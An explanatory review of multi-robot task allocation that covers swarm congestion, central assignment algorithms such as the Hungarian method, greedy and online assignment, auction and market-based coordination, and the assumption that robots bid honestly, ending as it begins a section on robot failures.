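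Kuckling and colleagues first studied a warehouse for an online fashion retailer, based on a system that the company EMHS was developing. Small robots, each carrying a bag, hang from a grid of one-way rails. When two robots need the same section of rail, the one with lower priority waits. The researchers varied how many robots per hour were called to the packing station and counted how many reached their destinations. At low rates, the number that reached their destinations rose in proportion to the number called. At about 10,000 robots called per hour, a few runs became congested and their output dropped sharply. At higher rates more runs jammed, until all of them did. Between the rate where jams first appeared and the rate where every run jammed, some runs performed as well as possible while others, at the same rate, delivered almost nothing.

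In the second task, robots nudged scattered objects towards a goal by circling them and gradually tightening the circle. In the third, a group of robots had to move towards a light that each robot could detect but not locate. Robots with a clear view of the light kept further from their teammates than robots in shadow, and the moves they made to avoid each other pushed the group towards the light. When there were too many robots, they kept making each other take avoiding action, and the group hardly moved.

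| Simulation | Range tested | Runs | Best average performance | Where runs begin to split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Varying arrival rates | 96 per rate | Not given as a single figure | About 10,000 arrivals per hour |
| Object clustering | 1 to 20 robots | 1,000 per team size | About 6 robots | 10 robots |
| Light-seeking | 2 to 40 robots | 800 per team size | About 15 robots | About 15 robots |

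Kuckling and colleagues warn that an operator who tunes a team for peak output may unknowingly put it close to breakdown. Their light-seeking results support this most clearly, because the split appeared at the size where the group moved fastest. In object clustering, the best size was about six, but teams didn't begin to split until they had ten members. The distance between peak output and collapse evidently depends on the task, and an operator can find it only by looking at individual runs.

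A team may also work well for a long time before it jams. Kuckling and colleagues say such a team is on "borrowed time", since a trial that ends before the jam would show only good performance. They present this as speculation about real fleets, and their evidence comes from simulations and mathematical models.

Hamann and Reina introduced one of these models, which divides robots into those working alone, those interacting with others and those that are blocked. Seven rates determine how quickly robots move between these states. With one set of rates, the number working alone peaks at a team size of 31 and drops steeply in larger teams. When Kuckling and colleagues made lone robots slower to start interacting, the model had two stable outcomes over a range of team sizes, one with many robots working alone and one with far fewer. A team in that range could settle into either, depending on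 its history.

Removing the last few robots added may not restore a jammed team's output, because the jam can persist at the smaller size. Kuckling and colleagues caution that adjusting a team while it is running, including by having robots retreat from crowded areas, may cause sudden jumps in performance if the team is near such a threshold.

### Dividing robots among several tasks

An operator with more robots than one task can use may be able to send some of them elsewhere. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (Atasoy Bingöl, Töpfer and colleagues, December 2025) presents a method for dividing robots among tasks that respond differently to extra robots. A planner needs a curve for each task showing its performance with any number of robots. The method then assigns robots according to marginal gain, the improvement a task would get from more robots.

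This is much faster than checking every possibility. There are 1,771 ways to divide 24 identical robots among four tasks if each task gets at least one. For 100 robots and ten tasks, there are about 1.7 trillion.

Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to decide whether a floor had more black or white tiles. Each robot examined part of the floor, and the group decided by majority vote. Without physical interference, larger groups were more accurate, but each added robot helped less. When robots could get in each other's way, accuracy rose and then fell as the group grew, a pattern the researchers described with the Universal Scalability Law.

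In small swarms, the best allocation put more robots on the easier floors than on the hardest ones, where black and white are almost equally common, because a majority vote among a few robots improves accuracy more on easier floors. If each robot is right 60% of the time, a majority of three independent robots is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right 51% of the time, the majority is right only 51.5% of the time. In one example with 24 robots and four tasks, the best allocation was 11, 9, 3 and 1, with more robots on the easier tasks. In large swarms, extra robots improve accuracy little on the easy tasks, so the best allocation shifts towards the hard ones. An operator who doubles the swarm therefore can't simply double every group, because the best proportions depend on the swarm's size.

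The objective also affects the result. Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues multiply the performances of the tasks, because they treat failure in one task as failure of the whole mission. A team that does very well at three tasks but makes no progress on the fourth would score zero. If they added the performances instead, neglecting the fourth task could make sense.

The allocation is guaranteed to be optimal only if several conditions hold. The robots must be identical, the tasks must not affect each other, and robots can't switch tasks once they have started. The formula also requires every robot to have a task, so the planner can't hold any in reserve, even if all the tasks are already overcrowded. Finally, each curve must be concave, so every additional robot brings a smaller gain, or a larger loss, than the one before. The curve in the earlier example, which peaks at 14 members, meets this condition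 only up to about 25. Beyond that, output keeps falling, but each added member reduces it by less than the one before.

The planner also needs the curves in advance, and measuring them requires many trials at each team size. If a task has two phases, a curve of average performance does not show the risk of a jam, so the method may assign a group size at which some runs collapse. A cautious planner could replace the average with the output that nearly all runs achieve, though the resulting curve might no longer be concave.

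## How well can a central planner assign tasks to robots?

If all the robots in a team are identical, a planner only has to decide how many to send to each task. If they differ in equipment, battery charge or position, it also has to choose which ones. A central planner collects every robot's utility (expected quality minus cost) for every task and chooses an assignment. Whether it can find the best assignment in a reasonable time depends on the type of problem.

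### Eight types of problem

Gerkey and Matarić classify problems by whether a robot can do several tasks at once, whether a task may need several robots, and whether the planner assigns tasks only for the present or also schedules later ones. This gives eight types:

| Robots can do | Tasks need | Planner assigns | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | One robot | For now | Each robot tracks one moving target | Exact solution is fast |
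| One task at a time | One robot | Over time | There are more deliveries than robots | NP-hard |
| One task at a time | Several robots | For now | Robots carry heavy objects together | NP-hard |
| One task at a time | Several robots | Over time | Packages of different sizes need different numbers of carriers | NP-hard |
| Several at once | One robot | For now | Robots run several sensing jobs each | NP-hard |
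| Several at once | One robot | Over time | Robots run sensing jobs on a timetable | NP-hard |
| Several at once | Several robots | For now | Patrols watch a building for smoke, intruders and open doors | NP-hard |
| Several at once | Several robots | Over time | Patrols also check one wing every hour | NP-hard |

NP-hard means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Small cases may still be easy, and approximate methods may do well on large ones.

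Tasks that need several robots are hard to assign partly because the planner has to compare groups, and a group's utility need not be the sum of its members' utilities. If a task requires a gripper, a group without one has zero utility for that task, however capable its members are. Ten robots can form 1,023 groups, and twenty can form more than a million. Airlines face the same mathematical problem when they schedule crews, and Gerkey and Matarić suggest using the approximate methods developed for crew scheduling. A planner can also rule out some groups in advance, such as any with two robots more than 50 metres apart.

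If there are more tasks than robots, the planner has to build a schedule. Gerkey and Matarić propose a shortcut in which the planner finds the best assignment for the first batch of tasks, then gives each remaining task to the best available robot as robots become free. This works best when few tasks remain after the first batch.

A small change to the constraints can turn an easy problem into a hard one. In *Distributed Algorithm Design for Constrained Multi-robot Task Assignment*, Luo (2014) considers robots with limited batteries. If the battery limits each robot to a fixed number of tasks, a planner can still find an exact solution quickly. If tasks use different amounts of energy and each robot has a total energy budget, the problem becomes NP-hard.

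The 2004 taxonomy covers only tasks that don't depend on each other. Korsah, Stentz and Dias (2013), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation*, argue that this is no longer sufficient, because realistic problems increasingly involve dependencies. A survey by Sims (2022) lists the four levels of dependency in their extended taxonomy:

- With no dependencies, a robot's utility for a task is the same whatever else happens.
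- With in-schedule dependencies, it depends on the robot's own other tasks. A robot may save a trip by doing two jobs in the same room, for example.
- With cross-schedule dependencies, it also depends on what teammates do and when. One robot may have to clear a road before another can use it.
- With complex dependencies, it also depends on how the team splits a larger job into tasks.

### Finding the best assignment

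The easiest of the eight types is known as the optimal assignment problem, which researchers first studied as a way to match workers to jobs. The planner chooses numbers α_ij, which are 1 if robot i does task j and 0 if not, to maximise the total utility:

U = Σ α_ij U_ij w_j

Here U_ij is the utility of robot i for task j, w_j is the priority of task j, and the sum covers every robot-task pair. Each robot can have at most one task, and each task can have at most one robot.

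Checking every possibility is practical only for small teams. Ten robots and ten tasks allow about 3.6 million complete assignments, and twenty of each allow about 2.4 quintillion. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best assignment without checking them all. Take two robots and two tasks of equal priority, with these utilities:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
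| Robot A | 10 | 9 |
| Robot B | 9 | 0 |

The most valuable single pair is robot A on task 1, but this leaves robot B with task 2, for a total of 10. The best assignment puts A on task 2 and B on task 1, for a total of 18. A is better at both tasks, but B is useful only on task 1. The Hungarian method reaches this answer as follows:

1. It gives every robot and every task a number, so that the numbers of any robot and task add up to at least the utility of that pair. A simple start is each robot's highest utility (10 for A and 9 for B) and zero for both tasks. These numbers add up to 19, so no assignment can be worth more than 19.
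2. It looks for a complete assignment that uses only pairs whose numbers add up to exactly their utility. So far, these are A with task 1 and B with task 1, and only one robot can have task 1.
3. It lowers the numbers of the competing robots and raises the number of the task they compete for, by just enough to make another pair available. Here the change is 1, so A has 9, B has 8 and task 1 has 1. A can now also take task 2.
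4. It repeats the last two steps until it finds a complete assignment. In this case A takes task 2 and B takes task 1. The numbers now add up to 18, the same as the total utility, which proves that no assignment is better.

For m robots and n tasks, the running time grows in proportion to mn², so doubling both numbers makes the calculation about eight times as long. Gerkey and Matarić timed the method on random utilities using a 700 MHz Pentium III processor. Problems with tens of robots and tasks took less than a millisecond, and those with 300 of each took less than a second. A team can therefore repeat the calculation many times while it works. Robot soccer teams, for instance, have at most 11 players and reconsider their roles about ten times a second.

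### Taking the best pair first

Most of the robot systems that Gerkey and Matarić reviewed used a greedy method, or something close to it, rather than an exact one. In one of them, Broadcast of Local Eligibility, the robots sent each other their utilities once a second. The system then assigned the robot and task with the highest utility as a pair, removed both from the list, and repeated this until no robots were left.

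This greedy method has a competitive factor of 2, so its total utility is always at least half of the best possible total. If it assigns a robot to a task with utility 10, it can block at most two pairs in the best assignment: the one that uses the same robot and the one that uses the same task. Neither can have a utility above 10, or the method would have chosen it first. Each greedy choice therefore blocks at most two pairs, neither of which is better than the pair chosen.

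In the two-robot example, the greedy total of 10 is 56% of the best total. If the two utilities of 9 were 9.99 instead, the greedy total would be just over 50% of the best, so the bound is about as tight as possible.

But the factor describes only the worst case. Gerkey and Matarić cite anecdotal evidence that the greedy method works extremely well on typical robot problems, and suggest that its performance depends on the pattern of utilities. For example, a robot that relies on a camera may assign high utilities to the targets it can see and zero to all others, while a robot that knows the distance to every target may assign utilities that decrease smoothly with distance. Gerkey and Matarić do not establish how well the greedy method does with each pattern.

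They also point out that exact methods could easily replace greedy ones in the small teams of the time. The greedy method is easier to program, but in a team of ten it saves less than a millisecond of computing time per assignment.

### When tasks arrive one at a time

In online assignment, a planner must assign each task before it knows what the next one will be, and it can't reassign robots that already have a task. Gerkey and Matarić's MURDOCH system gave each new task to the best available robot. They report that this method has a competitive factor of 3 and that no online method can guarantee a better factor under these conditions.

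A case with two robots shows why. Suppose that A and B each have a utility of 1 for the first task, and the planner gives it to A. The second task is then worth 2 if A does it and nothing if B does it. The planner gets a total of 1, but would have got 3 by giving the first task to B. If it had chosen B, though, the second task could have been worth 2 for B and nothing for A. Refusing the first task doesn't help either, because there may be no second task, and the total would then be zero.

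This argument assumes that the planner follows a fixed rule, so its choice is predictable. A planner that tossed a coin to assign the first task would do better on average, getting 1 half the time and 3 half the time, for an average of 2. But it could still get only a third of the best total on any one occasion.

The guarantee also depends on the utilities. As Luo, Chakraborty and Sycara (2012) note in *Competitive Analysis of Repeated Greedy Auction Algorithm for Online Multi-Robot Task Assignment*, the factor of 3 holds only under certain assumptions about payoffs. The standard assumption is a version of the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For any two robots and any two tasks, it requires that:

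U(A,2) ≤ U(A,1) + U(B,1) + U(B,2)

This limits how much the team can lose by committing a robot too early. Suppose the planner gave task 1 to A and later has to use B for task 2, although A would have been better. B was still free when task 1 arrived, so U(B,1) can't be higher than U(A,1). A's utility for task 2 is therefore at most twice the team's gain on task 1 plus its gain from using B on task 2. Each gain counts once for its own task and at most twice for a later one, which gives the factor of 3.

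The condition always holds if the highest utility is no more than three times the lowest. It can easily fail in a team of specialists. For example, if A and B are each worth 1 on the first task, and only A can do the second, where it is worth 100, the left side of the inequality is 100 and the right side is 2.

Without such a condition, no online method has any guarantee. *Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching* (Fahrbach, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains this using online advertising, and the same argument applies to a single robot. Suppose the first task is worth 1 and the second will be worth either nothing or a very large amount, W. A robot that accepts the first task may miss out on W, and one that waits may end up with nothing. Since the planner can't tell the two cases apart when the first task arrives, any fixed choice can turn out arbitrarily bad.

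A planner can do better if robots can drop a task when a more valuable one comes along. The team then gets credit only for the most valuable task each robot received. A greedy method achieves at least half of the best total, whatever the utilities. Researchers took more than a decade to improve on this. Fahrbach and colleagues reached 50.86% on average with a method that makes some choices at random, and Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026) raised this to 55.6% in *Online Edge-Weighted Matching Beyond 0.55*. Both results assume that the team loses nothing when a robot drops a task. That is plausible for an advertisement, but less so for a robot that has already driven halfway across a building.

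If the planner can also give dropped tasks to other robots, it can solve the whole assignment problem again whenever a task arrives. The factor of 3 therefore comes from committing to assignments without knowing what comes next, and it doesn't apply to a central planner that can revise them.

### Objections to a central planner

Central allocation requires a lot of communication because the planner needs every robot's utility for every task. With n robots and n tasks, sending each utility separately takes n² messages, or 40,000 for a team of 200. If each robot sends all its utilities in one longer message, the team of 200 needs only 200 messages. An auction usually needs far fewer than n² messages, and sometimes fewer than n.

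Gerkey and Matarić conclude that central assignment is probably the better choice for teams of fewer than about 200 robots, because it usually runs faster than an auction and the difference in communication matters only in larger teams. The figure of 200 is a rough judgement, because they timed the calculation but did not test the radio traffic of a team that size. Computers have become much faster since 2004, so the calculation is now even less likely to limit team size.

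Another common objection is that if the planner's computer breaks down, nobody assigns the tasks. Luo lists this among the reasons to prefer distributed methods, along with central controllers' slow reactions to local changes and the difficulty of using them with large teams in the field. But central allocation doesn't have to depend on one machine. In robot soccer, the players commonly broadcast their utilities, and each then runs the same assignment algorithm on its own computer. If one player breaks down, the others can still work out an assignment.

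Running the planner on every robot works only if the robots have the same information. In the earlier example, suppose that robot B never receives A's utility of 9 for task 2 and treats it as zero. B then calculates that the best assignment is A on task 1 and B on task 2, with a total of 10. A has all the utilities and correctly calculates that it should do task 2. Both robots go to task 2, and neither does task 1. This approach removes the single point of failure but makes the team more vulnerable to lost messages.

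Information can also go out of date. Gerkey's project page, *Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, notes that an assignment made only once may be the best at first but gets worse as conditions change. A robot may find its route blocked or use more battery power than expected, and if one fails, the planner has to detect the failure and reassign its task. The planner can correct for these changes by repeating the calculation, which takes little computation for small teams, but the robots have to send new utilities each time.

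Frequent updates, however, can lead robots to keep swapping tasks without finishing any. The designers of one soccer team in Gerkey and Matarić's review tried to prevent this by letting two players swap roles only if both would gain. Like the simpler greedy methods, their method did not guarantee the best assignment.

The objections to central planning are fairly weak for a small team in constant radio contact. They are stronger for a large team spread over a wide area, where messages may arrive late or not at all, a problem that faster computers don't solve.

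### When one robot's task changes another's utility

All the competitive factors above assume that a robot's utility for a task doesn't depend on what its teammates are doing. The planner can then add up the utilities of the robot-task pairs to get the team's total. Gerkey and Matarić state that their analysis doesn't cover interrelated utilities, which they say can arise whenever physical interference significantly affects performance.

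Suppose both tasks in the two-robot example lie behind the same narrow door. If both robots go, they delay each other, and each loses 5 points of utility. The Hungarian method still assigns A to task 2 and B to task 1, with an expected total of 18, but the team achieves only 8. Sending A to task 1 and leaving B idle would have achieved 10. The method found the best assignment for the utilities it was given, but those utilities did not account for the delay at the door.

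In principle, the planner could estimate the utility of each complete assignment, including any interference, but this would require far more information. For ten robots and ten tasks, the planner needs only 100 estimates if the utilities are independent. If each robot's utility depends on what all the others are doing, it may need a separate estimate for each of the 3.6 million complete assignments.

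The utilities of tasks can depend on each other even when robots don't interfere with one another. When robots explore a building, the distance a robot travels to reach a room depends on which room it visited before. Planning their routes is a version of the travelling salesperson problem, where the aim is to find the shortest route through a set of places. This is NP-hard even for one robot.

Tasks that must be done in a certain order or at the same time cause similar difficulties. A planner could treat a set of linked tasks as one large task for several robots, which would fit the taxonomy. But Gerkey and Matarić point out that the difficulty would remain, because the planner would have to estimate how well each possible group of robots could coordinate the parts.

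Dahl, Matarić and Sukhatme, who doubted that anyone could accurately model the effects of interference in advance, tested an alternative. In their experiment, robots carried goods and chose among several roads, which became slower when teammates used them too. Each robot kept its own estimate of how useful each road was and updated it after using the road. The robots exchanged no messages but still did better than robots that didn't learn.

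## What is gained and lost when robots bid for tasks?

When robots bid for tasks, each one calculates how well it could do a task and sends only the result. This spreads the planning across the team, but a bid leaves out most of the robot's information. How much the team loses depends on what the robots can bid on and whether they can bid again.

Roboticists took the idea of bidding for tasks from research on networks of computers. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers can share work without a central controller. A computer with a task to assign becomes its manager and announces it to the others. The announcement briefly describes the task and states who may bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Idle computers rank the announcements they receive and bid on the task that suits them best. The manager chooses a winning bidder, called the contractor,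 which does the task and reports the result. A contractor can also split its task and auction the parts, so a computer can be a contractor for one task and a manager for another.

Bidding lets both the bidder and the manager assigning the task influence the match. Smith simulated a network in which sensors had to find computers, called managers, to process their signals. Each sensor bid to the nearest manager, because communication was more reliable over short distances. The managers needed sensors that together covered an area with a suitable mix of types, so each bid listed the sensor's position and equipment. Most later robot auctions have reduced the bid to a single number, which makes it easy to pick a winner but doesn't show whether two bidders would complement each other.

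In Smith's protocol, bids were binding and a computer could have several outstanding at once, so it could win several tasks and queue them while other computers sat idle. Smith accepted this because letting winners refuse tasks would have required more messages. When the network was so busy that no computer answered task announcements, idle computers could announce that they were available instead. Smith thought the protocol worked best for large, fairly independent tasks.

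### One auction, step by step

Gerkey and Matarić (2002), in *Sold!*, adapted the contract net to physical robots. Their system, MURDOCH, auctions each task as it arrives:

1. **Announcement.** An auctioneer, which may be a robot or a program acting for a user, broadcasts the task and a formula for scoring bidders. It addresses the message to the equipment the task requires, such as a camera and a laser, so only available robots with that equipment receive it.
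2. **Scoring.** Each of these robots applies the formula to its own sensor data. For a task at a particular place, the score might be the robot's distance from it.
3. **Bid.** The robots broadcast their scores.
4. **Award.** After 1.5 seconds, the auctioneer picks the best score and gives the winner a contract for a limited time.
5. **Monitoring.** The auctioneer checks the winner's progress and keeps renewing the contract until the task is finished. If the winner stops responding or makes too little progress, the auctioneer can give the task to another robot.

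Gerkey and Matarić ran the system for about three hours with seven robots and a desktop computer with an overhead camera. Tasks such as tracking an object or clearing away boxes arrived at random. The team completed 49 of them, and robots left to recharge 12 times. Messages used an average of 0.66 kilobits per second of the radio network's capacity of about 1,900.

In another test, two robots pushed a box that blocked their view of the goal. A third robot watched the box and auctioned three-second pushing tasks, so the pushers' jobs could change as the box turned. The team succeeded in 36 of 40 trials, although the researchers disabled a pusher in 30 of them.

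MURDOCH gives each task to the best robot available at that moment, so the order in which tasks arrive can matter a great deal. Suppose one robot has a camera and a laser, and another has only a camera. If the robot with both is slightly closer to a task that needs only a camera, it wins that task. If the next task needs a laser, no suitable robot is free. The greedy methods in the previous section have the same weakness, and collecting bids doesn't remove it.

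### How prices can lead to the best assignment

An auction can do as well as the Hungarian method if robots are able to outbid each other. In *Auction Algorithms*, Bertsekas explains a method, first proposed in 1979, that gives every task a price. A robot values a task at its utility minus the current price. A robot without a task bids on the one it values most, and raises its price by:

γ = v − w + ε

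Here v is the value of the robot's best task, w is the value of its second-best task, and ε is a small positive number. The robot takes the task from whichever teammate holds it, and that teammate must bid again. The auction ends when every robot has a task.

The two robots in the previous section show how this works. Robot A had utilities of 10 for task 1 and 9 for task 2, while robot B had 9 and 0. With both prices starting at zero and ε = 0.4, the auction takes three bids:

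| Bidder | Value of task 1 | Value of task 2 | Price increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1.4 | A takes task 1 at a price of 1.4 |
| B | 7.6 | 0 | 8.0 | B takes task 1 at a price of 9.4 |
| A | 0.6 | 9 | 8.8 | A takes task 2 at a price of 8.8 |

The total utility is 18, the same as with the Hungarian method. Robot A never received B's utilities, but B's bid raised the price of task 1 enough that A was better off with task 2.

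To see why this works, suppose every robot ends up with the task it values most at the final prices, where value is utility minus price. No other assignment can then have a higher total value. Every complete assignment uses each task once, so the prices add up to the same amount regardless of which robot does which task. The assignment with the highest total value therefore also has the highest total utility.

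Because of ε, a robot may end up with a task worth up to ε less to it than the best one. For n robots, the total is therefore within nε of the best possible. If all utilities are whole numbers and ε is less than 1/n, the allocation is optimal, because different totals differ by at least 1. In the example, ε had to be below 0.5.

Without ε, the auction might never end. A robot that values two tasks equally would raise the price by zero, so three robots competing for two equally good tasks could keep taking them from each other. A positive ε eventually ends the contest, but this may take a long time. Suppose two tasks are each worth 100 to all three robots, and a third task is worth nothing. With ε = 0.3, the robots make more than 300 bids before one of them settles for the third task. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) calls such contests price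 wars. The usual remedy is to run the auction with a large ε first, then run it again with a smaller ε, starting from the resulting prices.

The Hungarian method also assigns prices to tasks. It changes them so that its upper bound on the total keeps falling, whereas an auction may temporarily raise the bound. Bertsekas reports that auction programs seem faster than Hungarian-method programs for many types of problem, but adds that assessments differ. The 2023 paper has no new timings, which Bertsekas left for a later report.

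For robots, speed on one computer matters less than what they have to communicate. A robot needs to know only its own utilities and the current prices, and the method still works if robots bid at different times using outdated prices. But they may have to exchange many messages. In the price war above, the robots made over 300 bids to assign three tasks, while a central planner would have needed nine utilities.

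### Three ways to auction a set of targets

Bertsekas's basic method gives each robot one task and assumes that utilities are independent, so it doesn't suit robots that each have several places to visit. Suppose a robot has one target 2 metres to its left and two targets to its right, at 2 and 3 metres. Once the robot has committed to the nearer target on the right, the farther one adds only 1 metre of travel instead of 3, but the one on the left adds 4 instead of 2.

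In *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, Koenig, Tovey and colleagues compare three auctions for a problem in which robots must visit every target with the least total travel and don't have to return to where they started. Bids measure travel, so the lowest bid wins.

In a combinatorial auction, robots bid on sets of targets, and the auctioneer picks the combination of sets that covers every target with the lowest total bid. This gives the best possible result if the robots bid on every set, but 30 targets form more than a billion sets. Finding the shortest route through even one large set is NP-hard, and so is choosing the winning bids. Practical versions consider only some of the sets, so they don't guarantee the best result.

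In parallel single-item auctions, robots bid on all the targets at once, and bid on each as if it were the only one. This requires little computation, but the robots can travel much farther than necessary. For example, ten targets might be in a row, 1 metre apart, each with a robot directly opposite it, 100 metres away. Every robot wins the target opposite it, and together they travel 1,000 metres. The robot at either end could have visited all ten in 109 metres. With more robots and longer distances, the ratio between the two totals can grow without limit.

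Sequential single-item auctions assign one target per round. A robot's bid is the amount by which the target would lengthen its route:

bid(r, t) = PC(r, T(r) ∪ {t}) − PC(r, T(r))

T(r) is the set of targets that robot r has already won, and PC is the cost of the shortest path through a set of targets from the robot's current position. The robot with the lowest bid across all targets wins the target it bid on, and the robots then bid again on the remaining targets.

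In one of Koenig and colleagues' examples, two robots must visit four targets. The best routes total 11, but the routes produced by the parallel auctions total 20. The following distances reproduce those totals. Target T1 is 3 metres north of robot 1, and T4 is 4 metres south of it. Robot 2 is 2 metres east of robot 1. T2 is 3 metres north of robot 2, and T3 is 4 metres south of it.

In the parallel auctions, each robot wins the two targets directly north and south of it. It drives 3 metres north and then 7 metres south, so the team travels 20 metres. It would be better for one robot to visit both northern targets and the other both southern ones. The sequential auction finds this solution:

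| Round | Winner | Winning bid | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot 1 wins T1 | 3 | Ties with robot 2's bid for T2 |
| 2 | Robot 1 wins T2 | 2 | T2 is close to T1; robot 2 bids 3 |
| 3 | Robot 2 wins T3 | 4 | Robot 1 is now committed to going north |
| 4 | Robot 2 wins T4 | 2 | T4 is close to T3 |

The winning bids add up to the total distance, 11 metres.

The sequential auction can still produce a poor allocation because it never reassigns a target. Suppose robot 1, target 1, robot 2 and target 2 stand in a row, 1 metre apart. The best plan is for each robot to visit the target to its right, for a total of 2 metres. But both robots bid 1 for target 1, and if robot 2 wins the tie, it also wins target 2, because going there adds 2 metres to its route, while robot 1 would have to travel 3. Robot 1 then does nothing, and robot 2 drives 3 metres, 1.5 times the best total.

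| Auction | Bids with 10 robots and 30 targets | Worst-case travel compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial | More than 10 billion | Equal to the best |
| Parallel single-item | 300 | No limit |
| Sequential single-item | At most 300 | Between 1.5 and 2 times the best |

The last entry is a range because researchers found a case with a factor of 1.5 and proved that it never exceeds 2. In their experiments, sequential auctions came close to the best total.

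### Why the total can at most double

The proof compares the robots' routes with the shortest network of links that connects every target to some robot. The best possible routes also form such a network, so the shortest network is at most as long as those routes.

Each round has a shortest link from any robot's starting point or a target already won to a target still available. The robot whose route includes the near end of that link could reach the new target by a detour along the link and back, so its bid is at most twice the link's length. The lowest bid wins, so the winning bid can't be higher. Koenig and colleagues show that these links, over all rounds, add up to no more than the length of the shortest network, so the robots' total travel is at most twice the best possible.

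This argument depends on several conditions:

- The robots know the terrain. If one finds its path blocked, the team auctions the unvisited targets again, but the guarantee covers only the new plan, and only if the updated map is correct.
- A given trip costs every robot the same. Otherwise, a link would not have a single length with which to compare their bids.
- A trip costs the same in both directions, or the way back from a detour could be far more expensive than the way there.
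- Travel costs satisfy the triangle inequality.
- The aim is to minimise total travel.

The factor-of-2 guarantee still holds if each robot, instead of finding its shortest route, keeps its existing route, tries the new target at every position in it and bids the smallest increase in length.

The right bidding rule depends on the team's aim. A plan with little total travel may give most of the work to one robot, which is a poor choice if the team has to finish quickly. *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005) analyses bidding rules for several aims. According to *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Kalra, Zlot and colleagues, 2005), if the aim is to finish as early as possible, each robot should bid the length of its whole route, not just the length a new task would add. With that rule, however, the worst case grows in proportion to the number of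 robots.

### Trading after the auction

Robots can correct some of an auction's mistakes by trading. In the row of two robots and two targets, robot 2 would save 2 metres by giving up target 1, and robot 1 could visit it by driving 1 metre. If robot 2 pays robot 1 the equivalent of 1.5 metres to take the target, both gain and the team's total driving distance falls to 2 metres.

*TraderBots* (Dias and Stentz, 2003) makes this kind of trade the basis of the whole system. Robots earn virtual money for completing tasks, pay for the resources they use and try to maximise their own profit. Dias and Stentz design the payments so that this also brings the team closer to its best solution. Kalra and colleagues give an example with robots on Mars that can earn up to $50 for visiting a site and pay $2 for every metre they travel. A robot 5 metres away bids $10 and beats one 10 metres away that bids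 $20. If the nearest robot would have to travel more than 25 metres, no robot takes the job, because the trip would cost more than the $50 it could earn.

A robot can also act as a "leader" that plans for part of the team. It looks for a better way to divide a group's tasks, buys those tasks from their current owners, pays other robots to do them and keeps the saving as profit. This adds some central planning without requiring one computer to plan for the whole team.

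Robots that accept only profitable deals may miss the best allocation, because they can get stuck when each trade on its own would make matters worse. Kalra and colleagues cite a proof by Sandholm that robots can reach the best allocation if they can also trade sets of tasks, swap tasks and make deals among several parties. This takes a finite but possibly large number of trades. Vidal found that teams sometimes did better in the long run if some robots accepted deals at a loss.

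### Auctions compared with other methods

In *A comparative study between centralized, market-based, and behavioral multirobot coordination approaches*, Dias and Stentz (2003) simulated a market, a central planner that could find optimal solutions, and a behaviour-based team whose robots followed their own rules with little planned interaction. Over a range of team sizes, the market's solutions compared well in quality with the central planner's, and its computing time compared well with the behaviour-based team's.

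Kalra and colleagues, including Dias and Stentz, report that the market found much better solutions than the behaviour-based team and used much less computing time than the central planner. In this task, the robots had to reach the last of several observation sites as early as possible, so the factor of 2 for total travel does not apply.

These results favour an intermediate approach, but they come from simulations by researchers who were developing their own market system. Dias, Zlot and colleagues (2005), in a shorter survey also called *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination*, acknowledge that such comparisons were "fairly limited" and that nobody had yet used a market with more than a few robots.

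Both surveys recommend central planning for small teams if the surroundings don't change or information about the whole team is easy to collect. An auction may then be harder to build and give worse results. For large teams with simple tasks and no strict need for efficiency, robots that follow local rules may be good enough, and an auction only adds messages and computation. Auctions are most useful between these extremes, when the tasks are largely independent but it matters which robot does each one.

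Auctions also suit teams whose members have different skills. The auctioneer doesn't need to know what each robot can do, because the robots account for their own abilities when they bid. The auctioneer can also add new tasks at any time. But calculating bids takes time, and a robot may miss deadlines if many auctions run at once. For tasks that require constant coordination, such as carrying a large object together, designers usually use auctions only to choose the participants.

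Dias and colleagues considered the lack of performance guarantees one of the biggest drawbacks of markets. Lagoudakis and colleagues addressed part of that problem in the same year, but only for tasks in which robots visit targets. The other main drawback was that markets had no formal method for designing costs and rewards. This second drawback is more fundamental, because even an optimal auction can only optimise the bids it receives. Bids based on distance, for example, leave out delays at a shared doorway, although a central planner's estimates may leave them out too.

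### The assumption that robots bid honestly

Human bidders often have reasons to misstate their costs. If the nearer robot in the Mars example knew that its rival would bid $20, it could bid $19 and make a $9 profit without changing who does the work. But if it misjudged its rival and bid $21, the job would go to the robot farther away, and the team would spend $10 more.

Economists have designed auctions that discourage such behaviour. In a Vickrey auction for a job, the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. The nearer robot would receive $20 if it bid its true cost of $10, so it could gain nothing by asking for more. Kalra and colleagues point out that some robot teams have used Vickrey auctions, but that robots designed to bid truthfully would win the same tasks in an ordinary auction.

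Koenig and colleagues say they can ignore strategic bidding because the designer controls both the auction and the robots' preferences. Gerkey and Matarić likewise assume that robots are "honest and cooperative" because they programmed the robots themselves. Designers have similar control even over the profit-seeking robots in TraderBots, because they set the rules that determine what is profitable.

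The guarantee for sequential auctions assumes that robots bid honestly. Suppose two robots are 100 metres apart, and each has a target 1 metre to its right. With honest bids, they travel a total of 2 metres. If the robot on the left always bids zero, it wins both targets and travels 101 metres. The auction has followed its rules, but the proof no longer applies because the winning bids don't measure the distance the robot will travel.

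Honest bids can also be wrong. A robot with a poor map may underestimate the length of a route, and in one of MURDOCH's tests, a robot that couldn't move still bid for pushing tasks. Bids also have to use the same units, or an auctioneer may choose a robot that reports 5 metres over one that reports 400 centimetres. Auctioning the tasks again can correct some of these errors if the robots have obtained better information, but not if they repeat the same faulty estimates.

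## What happens to a robot team when members fail or send false information?

Central plans and auctions both assume that a robot will finish the task it gets. In practice a battery runs out, a wheel jams, a radio loses contact or a faulty sensor produces wrong readings. Teammates see each of these failures differently:

| What goes wrong | Does the robot still send messages? | Does it still do its task? |
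|---|---|---|
| It stops completely | No | No |
| It half works | Yes | Badly or not at all |
| It loses contact | No | Yes |
| It sends false information | Yes | Possibly |

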